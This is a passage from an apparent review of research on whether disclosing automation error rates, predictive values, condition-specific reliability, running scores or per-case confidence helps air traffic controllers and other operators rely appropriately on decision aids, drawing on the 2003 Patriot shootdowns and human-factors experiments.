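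The rule also assumes that she would notice every error. If she turns an aircraft after an alert, she never finds out whether the conflict was real. She may also not notice a missed conflict if a pilot happens to turn in time. False alarms are easier to see, so she will probably learn more from experience about these annoying errors than about the missed conflicts that endanger aircraft.

A short record that includes errors is no more informative. If two of her first ten alerts are false, the share of all alerts that are false could be from about 3 to 56 per cent, on the usual 95 per cent interval. So two colleagues could use the same tool for a week and form opposite opinions of it, each with some evidence.

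### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at threats. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, so it does more than what "decision support" usually means. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March, the system classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. On 2 April, a Patriot unit destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 after the system reported a ballistic missile.

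An Army general asked the Army Research Laboratory to find out how this had happened. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, describes the results (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it). A series of operational tests had indicated that the Patriot's automatic logic could misclassify what it tracked. Developers did not fully correct the problem in later software, and the information never reached operators' training or standing procedures. Hawley leaves open whether nobody informed the users or they were told and did little about it.

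The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and that the system's largely automatic way of working would have suited a heavy missile attack. Army investigators criticised the training for its emphasis on "rote drills". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

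The Army had once been more cautious. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, recalls that early studies found automatic mode unsuitable against conventional aircraft, and that the original guidance told crews not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army considered the results a triumph, despite a clock error that let one Scud through. Anecdotal reports described close calls with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns, and Hawley thinks the Army's self-congratulation made it complacent. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

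Crews could hardly have discovered the danger for themselves. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the campaign, and Patriot units shot down two of them, or about one in 20,000. By the rule of three, an observer would have to watch about 60,000 friendly sorties without an error to rule out a rate that high, which is more than the coalition flew. A simple reliability figure would not have alerted crews either. US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements, nine of them against real missiles, so a decision to fire was right 82 per cent of the time. That is above the 70 per cent threshold in the FAA's handbook, but the Army considered the result unacceptable.

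It is harder to show that knowing the error rate would have saved the aircraft. The tests had shown that misclassification happened, but the Defense Science Board's public summary gives no rate, and its full report is classified. The Board also blamed a separate problem with the radio system that aircraft use to identify themselves as friendly. That system had performed poorly in many training exercises, so its failure in Iraq was "not exactly a surprise". The Register (2004) reported that the British defence ministry linked the loss of the Tornado to a failure of this kind, and to inexperienced troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them identify the aircraft.

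The F/A-18 is an even weaker example, because the officer involved needed to know what mode the system was in, and an error rate would not have told him. Commanders had seen the error with the Tornado, so they sensibly put the launchers on standby to allow a second look before anything fired. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The units under him were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, the officer either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

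The US Navy runs a similar system, Aegis, with more emphasis on human judgement. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual which warns that the identification equipment may be "functioning improperly". The warning includes no error rate, but it is more than the Patriot crews seem to have received. The Navy had a disaster of the opposite kind in 1988, when the crew of the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. They were under attack from Iranian boats, and stress may explain more of the mistake than any long-standing distrust of the system.

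### Controllers who coped with large errors

NASA's 2013 simulation seems at first to show that controllers can do without error figures. Mercer and colleagues recruited four retired controllers, with an average of nearly 24 years' experience, to work in two separate teams. Their task was to deliver arriving aircraft to a point near Atlanta on schedule while their tools used the wrong winds and descent rates. In the 12 main runs, they delivered 578 of 598 aircraft within 25 seconds of the scheduled time. The success rate was at least 94 per cent at every level of error, and the controllers' workload ratings hardly changed. Performance did not fall even when the researchers raised the wind error to 40 knots.

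But these controllers knew about the errors. *Controller Strategies for Automation Tool Use under Varying Levels of Trajectory Prediction*, by Morey, Prevôt and colleagues, reports that the researchers outlined the source and level of error before each run. The wind error also stayed the same for the whole 55 minutes, so the controllers could work out its effect from the first few arrivals. One said that he understood the problem after watching two aircraft cross the target point. To compensate, they might leave 30 to 50 seconds of delay on the display when handing an aircraft to the next controller, instead of none. They often used different allowances for the two arrival routes because the wind affected each differently.

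This kind of allowance works only if the error keeps roughly the same size and direction. If a tool is 30 seconds early with one aircraft and 30 seconds late with the next, a fixed correction does not help. Mercer and colleagues acknowledge that more frequent changes in the error would probably have disrupted the controllers' learning. They close by suggesting that automation "does not have to be perfect, just predictable". The controllers also got feedback on every arrival, and rare conflicts do not provide such regular feedback.

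Less reassuringly, the study had five losses of separation between aircraft, all in runs with large errors in both wind and aircraft performance. Mercer and colleagues suggest that correcting for the tools may have distracted controllers from neighbouring aircraft. Five events are too few to confirm this, and two happened in a run where the researchers had removed most of the advanced tools.

Hunt, who used the same simulation for a thesis, asked the controllers about their trust after each run. At every level of error, they agreed much more strongly with favourable statements about the automation than with unfavourable ones. Their continued use of the tools is weaker evidence of trust, because the researchers had told them to keep using the automation for as long as they could. As the errors grew, one of the two high-altitude controllers in Morey and colleagues' study seemed to treat the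 tools' figures more as a rough guide, while the other did not change his habits. Both nearly always delivered their aircraft on time.

One low-altitude controller stopped using the speed advisory after the second run, complaining that it was "jumping all over the place". The first two runs were the ones with no deliberate error, though the predictions were still imperfect because aircraft in descent could drift up to ten knots from their target speed. This is only one case, but it suggests that controllers may abandon a tool that looks erratic on the screen even when they have been told its error is low.

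### Does unknown error destroy trust?

*False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) provides a better test, using real traffic. It examined aircraft tracks and controllers' actions around 495 conflict alerts at US en route centres. The researchers expected a "cry wolf" effect, in which controllers respond slowly or not at all to true alerts. About 45 per cent of the alerts were false, ranging from 28 to 58 per cent between centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones or that responses were slower at those centres. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, much as in the FAA study that IFATCA describes. Hunt cites this paper for the harm that false alarms do, but that was its hypothesis,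 which the records did not support.

The controllers avoided the matchers' mistake because their disagreements with the tool were not random. They could use the radar picture to decide which alerts not to act on. When a conflict was hard to visualise, they depended more on the system to warn them but complied less with its warnings. They were both over-relying and under-relying on the tool when they were least able to check it themselves.

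The study gives only limited support for leaving error rates unknown. Controllers at different centres may differ in ways unrelated to their alerts, and true alerts that controllers ignore are probably so rare that 495 cases could easily include none. A system with 45 per cent false alerts is also far better than the West African one, where more than 99 per cent were false.

The claim that unknown error destroys trust is therefore too strong. The students in Dzindolet and colleagues' study did lose trust after they saw the aid fail and had no way to tell how often it would fail again. Experienced controllers kept using their alerts sensibly, drawing on knowledge they had presumably gained from daily use. NASA's controllers are not evidence either way, because they had been briefed. The Patriot crews contradict the claim. They kept trusting the system because its errors were too rare for them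 to see.

If that reading is right, a controller has less need for a published figure on frequent false alarms, because she can observe them and often check them against the radar. She most needs published figures on misses and on rare, serious errors, because she could use the tool for years without learning how often they occur.

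## Does telling operators the overall error rate improve their decisions?

The simplest way to tell a controller how reliable her tool is is to give her one number, such as "right 75 per cent of the time". Several research teams have tested statements like this, though none of the experiments below involved air traffic controllers. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) noted that there was still no conclusive evidence on whether information about a model's performance is useful, or to whom.

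Telling operators a tool's overall error rate can affect how much they trust it, how much they rely on it, and how well they do the task. They may trust the tool more without changing how they act, or they may rely on it more and do worse because it is less accurate than they are. An experiment that finds higher trust has therefore not shown that decisions improved.

### Informed and uninformed users

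Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) used a simulated aid for telling friend from enemy in combat to compare participants who were told how reliable it was with participants who had to work it out themselves. In systems of this kind, a device on a soldier's rifle sends a signal and a device on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. If no answer comes, the target may be an enemy or a friend whose equipment has failed, so the soldier needs to know how often silence means "enemy". This line of research measures reliance by *response bias*, which here means how readily a person decides "enemy" regardless of what he can see. A soldier should be readier to shoot if silence means an enemy in 80 per cent of cases than if it means one in 60 per cent.

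*Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as evidence that users are not sensitive to a system's reliability unless they have an accurate description of it or feedback about it. This supports disclosing the error rate, though users with good feedback might manage without it.

A larger experiment found no benefit from telling people a system's accuracy. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, asked 281 people recruited online to accept or reject ten loan applications, with a small bonus for each correct decision. Participants first decided on each application after reading 12 facts about it, such as the applicant's income. They then saw an AI system's recommendation and could change their decision. One group saw only the recommendation, and another also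 read that the system was 75 per cent accurate. It was actually right on seven of the ten applications.

Telling people the overall error rate had no significant effect on their trust in the system, how often they followed it, or their accuracy, which was 55 per cent with the figure and 54 per cent without it. People's general tendency to trust automation better predicted how often they agreed with the system. Both groups would have scored 70 per cent by accepting every recommendation.

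The participants' disagreements with the system were worse than random. Across the whole experiment they agreed with it about 70 per cent of the time and were right 52 per cent of the time. By the earlier formula for probability matching, someone who agreed in a random 70 per cent of cases would have been right more often:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

About half of their errors came from accepting bad recommendations and half from rejecting good ones. Since three recommendations in ten were bad, they must have accepted about four-fifths of the bad ones and rejected about a third of the good ones.

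In a pilot study, 20 people working without advice got only 43 per cent of the applications right. He and colleagues suspect that participants in the main experiment overestimated their own skill and so saw no reason to defer to a system that was right three times in four. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure how skilled the participants thought they were.

The researchers had expected the obstacle to be that people do not fully understand what "75 per cent accurate" means. They gave a third group the same figure with a comparison, for example that the system was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast. This group did significantly worse, at 48 per cent, perhaps because the comparison reminded people that the system could be wrong. A quarter of those who disliked the comparisons said the percentage was clear enough on its own. A follow-up with 248 people also did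 not find that comparisons helped them rely on the system appropriately.

### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

Another possible reason for the lack of effect is that 75 per cent is close to what people already assume. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) provide some evidence for this in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. In their three online experiments, participants read about someone who had been on a speed date and guessed whether that person wanted to see the date again. They then saw a machine-learning model's prediction and could revise their guess.

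In the largest experiment, the researchers told each of the 1,994 participants that the model was 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent accurate, or gave no figure. The team had built models that achieved each of these accuracies on other data, but everyone saw the same 40 predictions, so any difference between the groups came from the statement alone. After 20 predictions, participants saw their own score and learned that the model had been right in 80 per cent of those cases.

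Before this halfway report, people told that the model was 90 or 95 per cent accurate followed it more often, and said they trusted it more, than the others did. People told 60 or 70 per cent behaved much like those given no figure. Without a figure, people seem to assume such a model is moderately good, so telling them it is 75 per cent accurate gives them little reason to change. Even the high figures had a limited effect. According to He and colleagues' summary, people's final answers matched the model's about 75 per cent of the time when they had no figure, and about 80 per cent when they were told 90 or 95.

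After the halfway report, the stated accuracy explained only 1.4 per cent of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer, down from about 6 per cent. A second experiment, with 757 people, compared stated accuracies of 60 and 90 per cent. When the model got all of the first 20 cases right, people who had been told the higher figure still followed it more often afterwards. When it got only 55 per cent of them right, the researchers could not detect a difference. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, a wider contrast between 50 and 90 per cent did have an effect even after the model had performed poorly. Seeing a model perform poorly therefore seems to weaken the influence of its stated accuracy without removing it.

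Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that a model's stated and observed accuracy generally influenced people more than its confidence in its predictions did.

Yin and colleagues measured trust and reliance but do not report whether people's decisions improved. Decisions probably did improve, because only 3.4 per cent of participants in the largest experiment matched the model's accuracy in the first half, so nearly everyone would have gained by following it more. If so, the people told that the model was 95 per cent accurate benefited from a figure that overstated its accuracy on their cases. An equally inflated figure for a model less accurate than its users would presumably also have raised reliance and made their decisions worse.

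### How experience revises the figure

The stated figure gives the user an expectation, which she then revises as she sees the tool at work. A simple model of this treats the figure as if it were a batch of earlier cases. Suppose she gives a stated accuracy s the weight of m cases, and then sees the tool answer k out of n new cases correctly. Her estimate of its accuracy becomes

(ms + k) / (m + n)

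Suppose a tool is right 75 per cent of the time, but its maker tells one user that it is right 90 per cent of the time and another that it is right 60 per cent of the time. If each user gives the stated figure as much weight as 20 observed cases, their estimates will be 82.5 and 67.5 per cent after they have seen 20 typical cases, and 77.5 and 72.5 per cent after 100. The two estimates start equally far from the true figure and approach it at the same rate.

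*The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use* (Barg-Walkow and Rogers, 2016) reports experiments in which people did two tasks at once with the help of an aid that was 75 per cent reliable. Participants were told that it was 90, 75 or 60 per cent reliable, and used it for two days in one experiment and four in another. At the start, each group expected the reliability it had been told. Those told 90 per cent lowered their estimates, which no longer differed from the aid's true reliability after the first day. Those told 60 per cent were still underestimating it when each experiment ended.

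The averaging model cannot explain why the effect of the low figure lasted longer. The reason may be that people notice failures more than successes. Yin and colleagues cite research on a simulated production line in which a system's failures affected trust more than its successes did. To correct the low figure, users would have to notice that the aid failed less often than they expected, which is easy to overlook.

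Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, found something similar when participants were given no reliability figure. Participants identified the dominant colour in an image, with an aid whose accuracy changed over 300 trials. Trust fell when the aid's accuracy rose from 50 to 100 per cent, but increased when it rose from 70 to 100 per cent. A poor first impression seems hard to undo, whether it comes from what users are told or from experience. A developer who understates a tool's reliability as a safety margin may therefore leave users with a lasting low opinion of it.

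That opinion may not change what they do. Barg-Walkow and Rogers found few differences between the groups in how much they used the aid, and concluded that incorrect statements of reliability do not appear to affect use. This seems to conflict with the dating experiments, in which the stated figure changed people's behaviour immediately. Time may explain part of the conflict, since the effect in the dating experiments was largest before people had seen any results, and Barg-Walkow and Rogers's study lasted for days. People doing two tasks at once may also have little time to check an aid, whatever they think of it. All three groups in the longer study heard a figure, so it cannot show whether a correct figure is better than none.

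Chen, Mishler and colleagues (2018), in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, compared telling people how reliable a tool is with letting them learn from feedback. In two experiments, participants used an automated detector to help them spot phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages that imitate genuine ones. The researchers varied the detector's reliability, whether people received a description of it, and whether they received feedback. Feedback brought trust closer to the detector's true reliability, in both what people said and what they did. The description only raised the trust people reported. People did much better with a more reliable detector, though the benefit could depend on how hard the emails were to judge.

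The "gap" in the title is a finding from research on choices between gambles. People who read that an outcome is rare tend to give it more weight than people who learn the odds by playing, many of whom have never seen it happen. This could be a reason to tell controllers about rare misses, although Chen and colleagues point out that their own experiments extended the idea to common events, where feedback arrives quickly.

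The averaging model suggests that a correct figure mostly saves time. It gives a new user the benefit of m cases she has not seen, and that advantage shrinks as she gains experience. This fits one of Schuler's results, that people who knew how likely the automation was to be right adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than those who did not.

### Success rates and failure rates

"Right 75 per cent of the time" and "wrong 25 per cent of the time" mean the same thing, but people are often more sensitive to a possible loss than to an equivalent gain. Telling users the failure rate instead of the success rate might therefore make them more careful.

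Li and colleagues tested this with 30 people, nearly all of them students, in a driving simulator in Munich. An automated car drove along a foggy road to a junction. The system then reported whether someone was about to cross and advised braking or driving on, and the participant had seven seconds to choose. The advice was right in 100, 75 or 50 per cent of the drives, with ten people at each level. Before each of 16 drives, a message described either the chance of success or the chance of failure. For the 75 per cent system, for example, the message gave either a "relatively high chance" of success or a "relatively low chance" of failure.

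The wording had no significant effect on trust, on how often people followed the advice, or on whether they made the right choice. Trust was slightly higher after the failure wording (3.56 out of 5, against 3.47), but the difference may well be due to chance. None of the messages included a number, so "wrong one time in four" might still have a different effect from "right three times in four". Every drive began with a message, so the experiment can't show how giving a message compares with giving no message.

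People followed the advice in 52, 76 and 100 per cent of drives when it was 50, 75 and 100 per cent reliable. They made the right choice in 98 per cent of all drives, which they could not have done by probability matching alone. They could see the road and reject the advice when it was wrong, whereas the loan applicants' files offered no such easy check.

### Does a good figure make people careless?

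One objection to publishing a low error rate is that it may make operators complacent. The driving experiment gives this some support. People with the perfect system rated their situational awareness at 2.74 out of 5, compared with 3.05 for the 75 per cent system and 3.26 for the 50 per cent system. One participant with the perfect system said that by the last few drives she had virtually stopped watching the road and followed the suggestions.

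But those participants had also seen the system give the right advice every time, which alone could have made them relax. Li and colleagues had no group that used the perfect system without a description, so they could not separate the effect of the description from the effect of the experience. The Patriot crews grew complacent without being given any figure. If good performance produces complacency by itself, withholding the figure will not prevent it.

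Some loss of vigilance may also be acceptable. Suppose a tool is right 95 per cent of the time and checking a recommendation catches four errors in five. Over 100 recommendations, a user who skips every check saves 100 checks but lets five errors through instead of one. That would be a bad trade-off for aircraft separation but might be a good one for sorting email. A user who knows the error rate can at least work out whether skipping the checks is worthwhile.

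The objection is much stronger if the figure is too high. If the tool is right only 80 per cent of the time, a user who stops checking lets through 20 errors in every 100 cases instead of four. When errors are frequent and visible, she will probably find out soon, as the people who were told 90 per cent did within a day.

Missed conflicts are different because few of them are discovered. Suppose a maker states that its tool misses one conflict in 1,000, but the true rate is one in 50. The chance that the tool will catch all of the next 35 real conflicts is 0.98³⁵, or about 49 per cent, so after 35 conflicts about half of the controllers who relied on it would have no evidence against the maker's claim. Understating the miss rate is therefore more dangerous than understating the false-alarm rate, and a buyer should demand better evidence for the stated miss rate.

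### When one figure is worth giving

Suppose an operator has to accept either the tool's answer or her own. She should choose whichever is more likely to be right, so an accuracy figure improves her decision only if it changes her mind about which is more likely. If she is right 60 per cent of the time and assumes that the tool is right 70 per cent of the time, learning that the tool's accuracy is actually 85 per cent should not change her choice, but learning that it is only 50 per cent should.

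A controller also has to know her own accuracy to compare it with the tool's. The participants in the loan experiment apparently did not know theirs, which may be why a true and easily understood figure did not help them. In the dating experiments, people saw their own score and the model's halfway through. They then followed the model more, even if they had been told it was 95 per cent accurate and saw it score 80, which was still better than their own score. Yin and colleagues suggest asking people to make their own predictions before they use a model, so that they can see how accurate they are. An air traffic agency could do this by testing controllers and the tool on the same recorded traffic and giving each controller both results.

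A single accurate figure is most likely to help a new user whose guess would otherwise be far off. It adds little for someone who gets quick feedback or can check each answer. It should matter most for errors that operators seldom see, because n stays small in the averaging model and the stated figure continues to dominate the estimate. For the same reason, a wrong figure is most harmful there. But this argument rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. The tools with known error rates in these studies made mistakes often, and no study gave people a true figure for a rare miss and then tested whether they caught more of them.

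A true figure can mislead if it combines different kinds of error. A controller who had heard only that the FAA's Conflict Probe was "92 per cent accurate" would expect most of its alerts to be real. After a few shifts of mostly false alerts, she would probably conclude that the tool was broken or that somebody had misled her.

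## Which form of the figure helps most?

A single overall figure gives a controller the same number whether or not the system has raised an alert, and in both calm and stormy weather. Developers can be more specific in at least four ways. The table uses invented numbers to show how each might look on her screen or in her training notes.

| Form | What the controller might see |
|---|---|
| Separate figures for alerts and misses | "Of 100 alerts, 15 are real. Of 100 conflicts, the tool misses 10." |
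| Conditions | "Less reliable for aircraft in a climb or descent." |
| Running score | "Last hour: 84% of predictions correct." |
| Confidence in each case | "Conflict: 70%." |

### Figures for alerts and for silence

Engineers usually measure a detection rate, but an operator who has just heard an alert needs its predictive value. In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) tested whether it matters which of the two figures people receive.

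The 60 participants, all university students, did two tasks at once. They used a joystick to steady a drifting circle, as if keeping a swarm of drones level, and reported whether any of four photographs from the drones showed a person. They could see only one task at a time and each round lasted ten seconds, so looking at the photographs took time away from the joystick. An automated detector sounded an alert when it found a person and otherwise stayed silent.

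Each student worked with two detectors, for 50 rounds each. The poorer one gave 13 true alerts and 11 false ones, missed two people, and correctly stayed silent 24 times. Three groups of students learned different figures calculated from these four counts. One group learned that the detector was right 74 per cent of the time. Another learned its predictive values: 54 per cent of its alerts were true, and nobody was present in 92 per cent of the rounds when it stayed silent. The third learned that it detected 87 per cent of the people and stayed silent in 69 per cent of the rounds without one.

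| What the group knew | Silences left unchecked (poorer / better detector) | Total score out of 15 (poorer / better detector) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 47% / 80% | 10.6 / 12.2 |
| Predictive values | 84% / 91% | 11.0 / 12.2 |
| Detection and correct-silence rates | 38% / 60% | 9.9 / 11.4 |

Students who knew the detection rates kept checking photographs when the detector was silent, and their joystick scores suffered. Those who knew the predictive values relied most on the detector's silence. Their total scores were significantly better than the detection-rate group's, but not significantly better than those of the group given one overall figure. The three groups reported similar trust and detected people about equally well, so the benefit came entirely from the attention the predictive-value group could give to the joystick task.

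The detection-rate group received instruction and, like all the students, had to calculate their own type of figure correctly from an example before the experiment. But to work out the chance that a silence is safe, they also needed the base rate, which the researchers did not give them, and had to apply Bayes' theorem in a ten-second round.

Du and colleagues judge the students against a doubtful standard. They reason that if 92 per cent of silences are safe, an ideal student would leave 92 per cent of them unchecked, which is probability matching again. The student cannot tell which silences hide a person, so she should treat them all alike. A correct detection earns at most five points, and only two silences in 26 hide a person, so a check gains her at most 0.4 of a point on average. She should never check if checking loses her more than that at the joystick, and always check if it loses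 her less. The scores suggest that it lost the students more, so the predictive-value group probably came closest to the best policy.

Earlier experiments fit this pattern fairly well. Disclosure helped in the combat-identification study by Wang and colleagues, which gave participants a predictive value. Du and colleagues describe a 2004 study by Bagheri and Jamieson, who told operators roughly how often an automated monitor caught faults and found no sign of a benefit. One exception is a 2017 sonar experiment by Fletcher and colleagues, in which rings showing the likelihood of a target did not help people tell targets from noise.

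Predictive values change with the base rate, which was 30 per cent in this experiment and is far lower for aircraft conflicts. A manufacturer therefore cannot give one predictive value that holds for every air traffic centre. It can supply detection and false-alarm rates, which each centre can use to work out predictive values for its own traffic. Controllers should still see the miss rate as well, because nearly all of a system's silences can be safe even when it misses many of the events it is meant to detect, as with the SafeOPS model.

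### Conditions in which the tool is worse

Even separate figures for alerts and silence are averages, and an average misleads when errors cluster in certain conditions. Suppose a tool recommends new routes for 1,000 flights in a season, 800 in fair weather and 200 near storms. It gives 20 bad recommendations in fair weather and 80 near storms, so it is right 90 per cent of the time overall. A traffic manager who chooses well 80 per cent of the time in any weather, and who knows only the average, should always follow the tool, which gives her 900 good routes. If she also knows that the tool is right only 60 per cent of the time near storms, she can choose for herself there and follow the tool in fair weather. She then gets 160 good routes near storms and 780 in fair weather, for a total of 940.

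Clustering also distorts what she learns from experience. After a month of fair weather, she will have seen the tool succeed more than 97 per cent of the time. Then, on a stormy afternoon, about eight of its 20 recommendations will be bad, when the average error rate would have led her to expect two. She might reasonably conclude that the tool had broken.

In *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017) tested whether people do better when they know the conditions. Their 16 volunteers worked at the FAA's technical centre but had no experience of traffic management. In each scenario they had four minutes to move five flights off a route that a storm had closed, and they scored points for choosing routes with mild weather, little congestion and short delays. A tool recommended one route or three, and the volunteers could look up the others after a three-second wait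 for each. They also had to report crowded sectors and sort messages, with four of each task in a quiet scenario and ten in a busy one.

The tool used one of two algorithms, each of which worked well in only one direction of flight. A tool that gave a single recommendation picked the best route for four flights out of five when its algorithm suited the direction, but never when it didn't. An overall average of 40 per cent would have described neither case. All the volunteers could see the algorithm's name and the direction of flight, but only half saw three extra slides that explained what the combination meant.

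The group with the extra slides did significantly better in busy scenarios, but the two groups scored about the same in quiet ones. This is probably because anyone with time to look up other routes could correct a bad recommendation, whereas busy volunteers had to know when they could skip the search. Volunteers who had seen the slides said they relied on the good recommendations much more than on the bad ones. The others said they relied on both about equally. They had a general warning that the tool's reliability would vary and saw after every scenario how well its recommendations had scored, but this did not show them when to be careful.

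This evidence is encouraging but limited, because each group had only eight novices. The difference between the groups across all scenarios could have been due to chance. The experiment also favoured this form of disclosure, because two labels on the screen completely determined the tool's reliability. A conflict tool's errors have several causes at once, and the controller cannot see some of them, such as an instruction that a colleague did not type in.

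Woroch and colleagues deliberately left percentages out of the slides. They cited Wiegmann's study of probability matching and inferred that precise figures might make people perform worse. But Wiegmann's participants had no such figure, as Zingale and Woroch later acknowledged in the FAA's handbook, so the study is no argument against giving people one. Nobody has yet compared the slides with a version that included numbers.

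The training need not be elaborate. Woroch and Zingale (2019), in *Traffic Flow Management (TFM) Tools*, gave eight new volunteers the same information in slides, without the first group's hands-on exercises. The new group did worse on its first practice scenario, but the researchers found no evidence of a difference in the main task.

### A running score

A tool can also record its recent accuracy and show it to the user. The Route Availability Planning Tool helps traffic managers predict which departure routes storms will block. Managers in New York have used it since 2002, according to *Strategies and Outcomes of New York Departure Reroutes*. Its weather data come from another system, which continually scores its forecasts of rain and storm height from 30, 60 and 120 minutes earlier against what happened. Zingale and Woroch report that some managers display these scores for their airport,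 on the map or in a small table, to judge how much to trust the current forecast.

Unlike a list of conditions written in advance, this lets a manager notice a bad day without knowing its cause. It suits weather because every forecast can be checked within two hours, whatever anyone does about it. A conflict alert is harder to score because the controller may remove the conflict by turning an aircraft.

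Any running score involves a trade-off between noise and delay. If a tool is right 80 per cent of the time, its score over the last 20 cases will usually fall between 65 and 95 per cent by chance alone, so a manager who watches it will react to changes that have not happened. Over the last 100 cases the usual range narrows to between 72 and 88 per cent, but the score reacts slowly. If the tool's accuracy suddenly drops to 50 per cent, after 20 more cases the shorter score will have fallen to about 50 per cent. The longer score will still be about 74 per cent, which is within its normal range, so a manager who watches it will miss some real changes.

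The weather score also covers only some of the uncertainty a manager faces. *Strategies and Outcomes of New York Departure Reroutes* lists demand and the responses of pilots and controllers as further uncertainties. Even with an accurate storm forecast, the manager can misjudge whether pilots will fly the route.

Zingale and Woroch report no experiment on whether the scores improve decisions. The nearest test is *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), in which 108 people answered questions about meals for diabetics with the help of an AI system. One group of 18 saw a chart of their own and the system's results over time. The abstract lists such charts among the displays that significantly improved performance, but in the results the gain in accuracy is not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.092, meaning that chance alone would produce a gain at least this large about 9% of the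 time). Another group of 18, who saw the system's confidence in each answer, had a clearly significant gain. With groups this small, the difference between the two displays could be due to chance.

### Confidence in each case

A running score covers the last hour, but the controller has to decide about the alert in front of her. Many tools can estimate how likely each output is to be right, and a display can show that estimate as a percentage, a colour or a trend.

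The best evidence that a continually updated confidence display helps professionals comes from *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006). Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a decision aid for icing. Ice can make an aircraft stall, or lose lift. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half also saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence and its recent trend. The pilots with the display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response if it did not work. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

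This experiment directly compared giving a figure for each case with giving one overall figure, and tested experienced people on a demanding task. McGuirl and Sarter argue that an overall figure makes it hard to decide, case by case, whether to follow the advice. The updated display could help with that only because the aid's confidence was somewhat related to whether it was right.

A tool is *calibrated* when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. (This is different from calibrated trust, which is a property of the user.) If a well-calibrated tool marks 100 outputs "80%", about 80 of them should be right. A tool that gets only 60 of them right is overconfident, and one that gets 95 right is underconfident.

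Calibration alone does not make a display useful. A tool that is right 80 per cent of the time could mark every output "80%" and be perfectly calibrated without showing which outputs to doubt. Another tool with the same accuracy might mark 50 outputs "90%", of which 45 are right, and 50 outputs "70%", of which 35 are right. If a user who is right 80 per cent of the time on her own follows the first 50 and decides the rest herself, she will get 45 + 40 = 85 right. The uniform display gives her no way to choose which outputs to follow.

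### When the confidence is wrong

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) examined the effect of poor calibration in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. The system was right 70 per cent of the time for everyone, but its average displayed confidence was 60 per cent for one group, 70 for another and 80 for the third.

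| Average confidence shown | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

An error of ten points in either direction therefore reduced the benefit by about two-fifths or more. The overconfident system led people to adopt more wrong advice, and the underconfident one led them to reject more good advice. Only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident system recognised that it was overconfident, and only 12 of the 42 with the underconfident system recognised that it was underconfident.

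The researchers repeated the experiment with another 126 people, who learned whether the system's confidence was too high, too low or correct, and whether each practice answer was right. This time about three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated system recognised the problem. They accepted less of the overconfident system's wrong advice, but they also came to distrust its predictions and rejected more of its good advice. Their results did not significantly improve. An engineer who knows that a display runs ten points high can correct it, which seems much more effective than asking users to correct for it in their heads.

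The usual correction is to compare the tool's stated confidence with its accuracy on cases it was not trained on, then adjust future confidence figures to match. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, did this with an AI system that classified photographs of skin as cancerous or benign. They grouped its outputs by stated confidence and measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The adjustment cut the average gap from 11 percentage points to 6, but both figures are rough because the ten groups contained only 50 test images in total.

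An average gap like this is a poor guide to rare, serious events. If a controller should act at a 5 per cent chance of conflict, a display that shows 2 per cent when the true chance is 8 per cent is off by only six points, but it will lead her to the wrong decision. Anyone checking a conflict tool's confidence should look most closely at the low probabilities around her threshold, where there may be many outputs but few real conflicts to test them against.

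Cao and colleagues also tested the wording. Fifty lay people judged 15 skin images, saw the AI system's answer, and could then change their own. Some saw no confidence figure, some saw the original percentage, and some saw the corrected one. A fourth group saw the corrected figure as counts: in 100 similar cases, the system would call 72 benign, and 51 of those 72 would really be benign. Only in this fourth group did people switch to the system's answer more often when it was more confident. The corrected percentage did no better than the original one.

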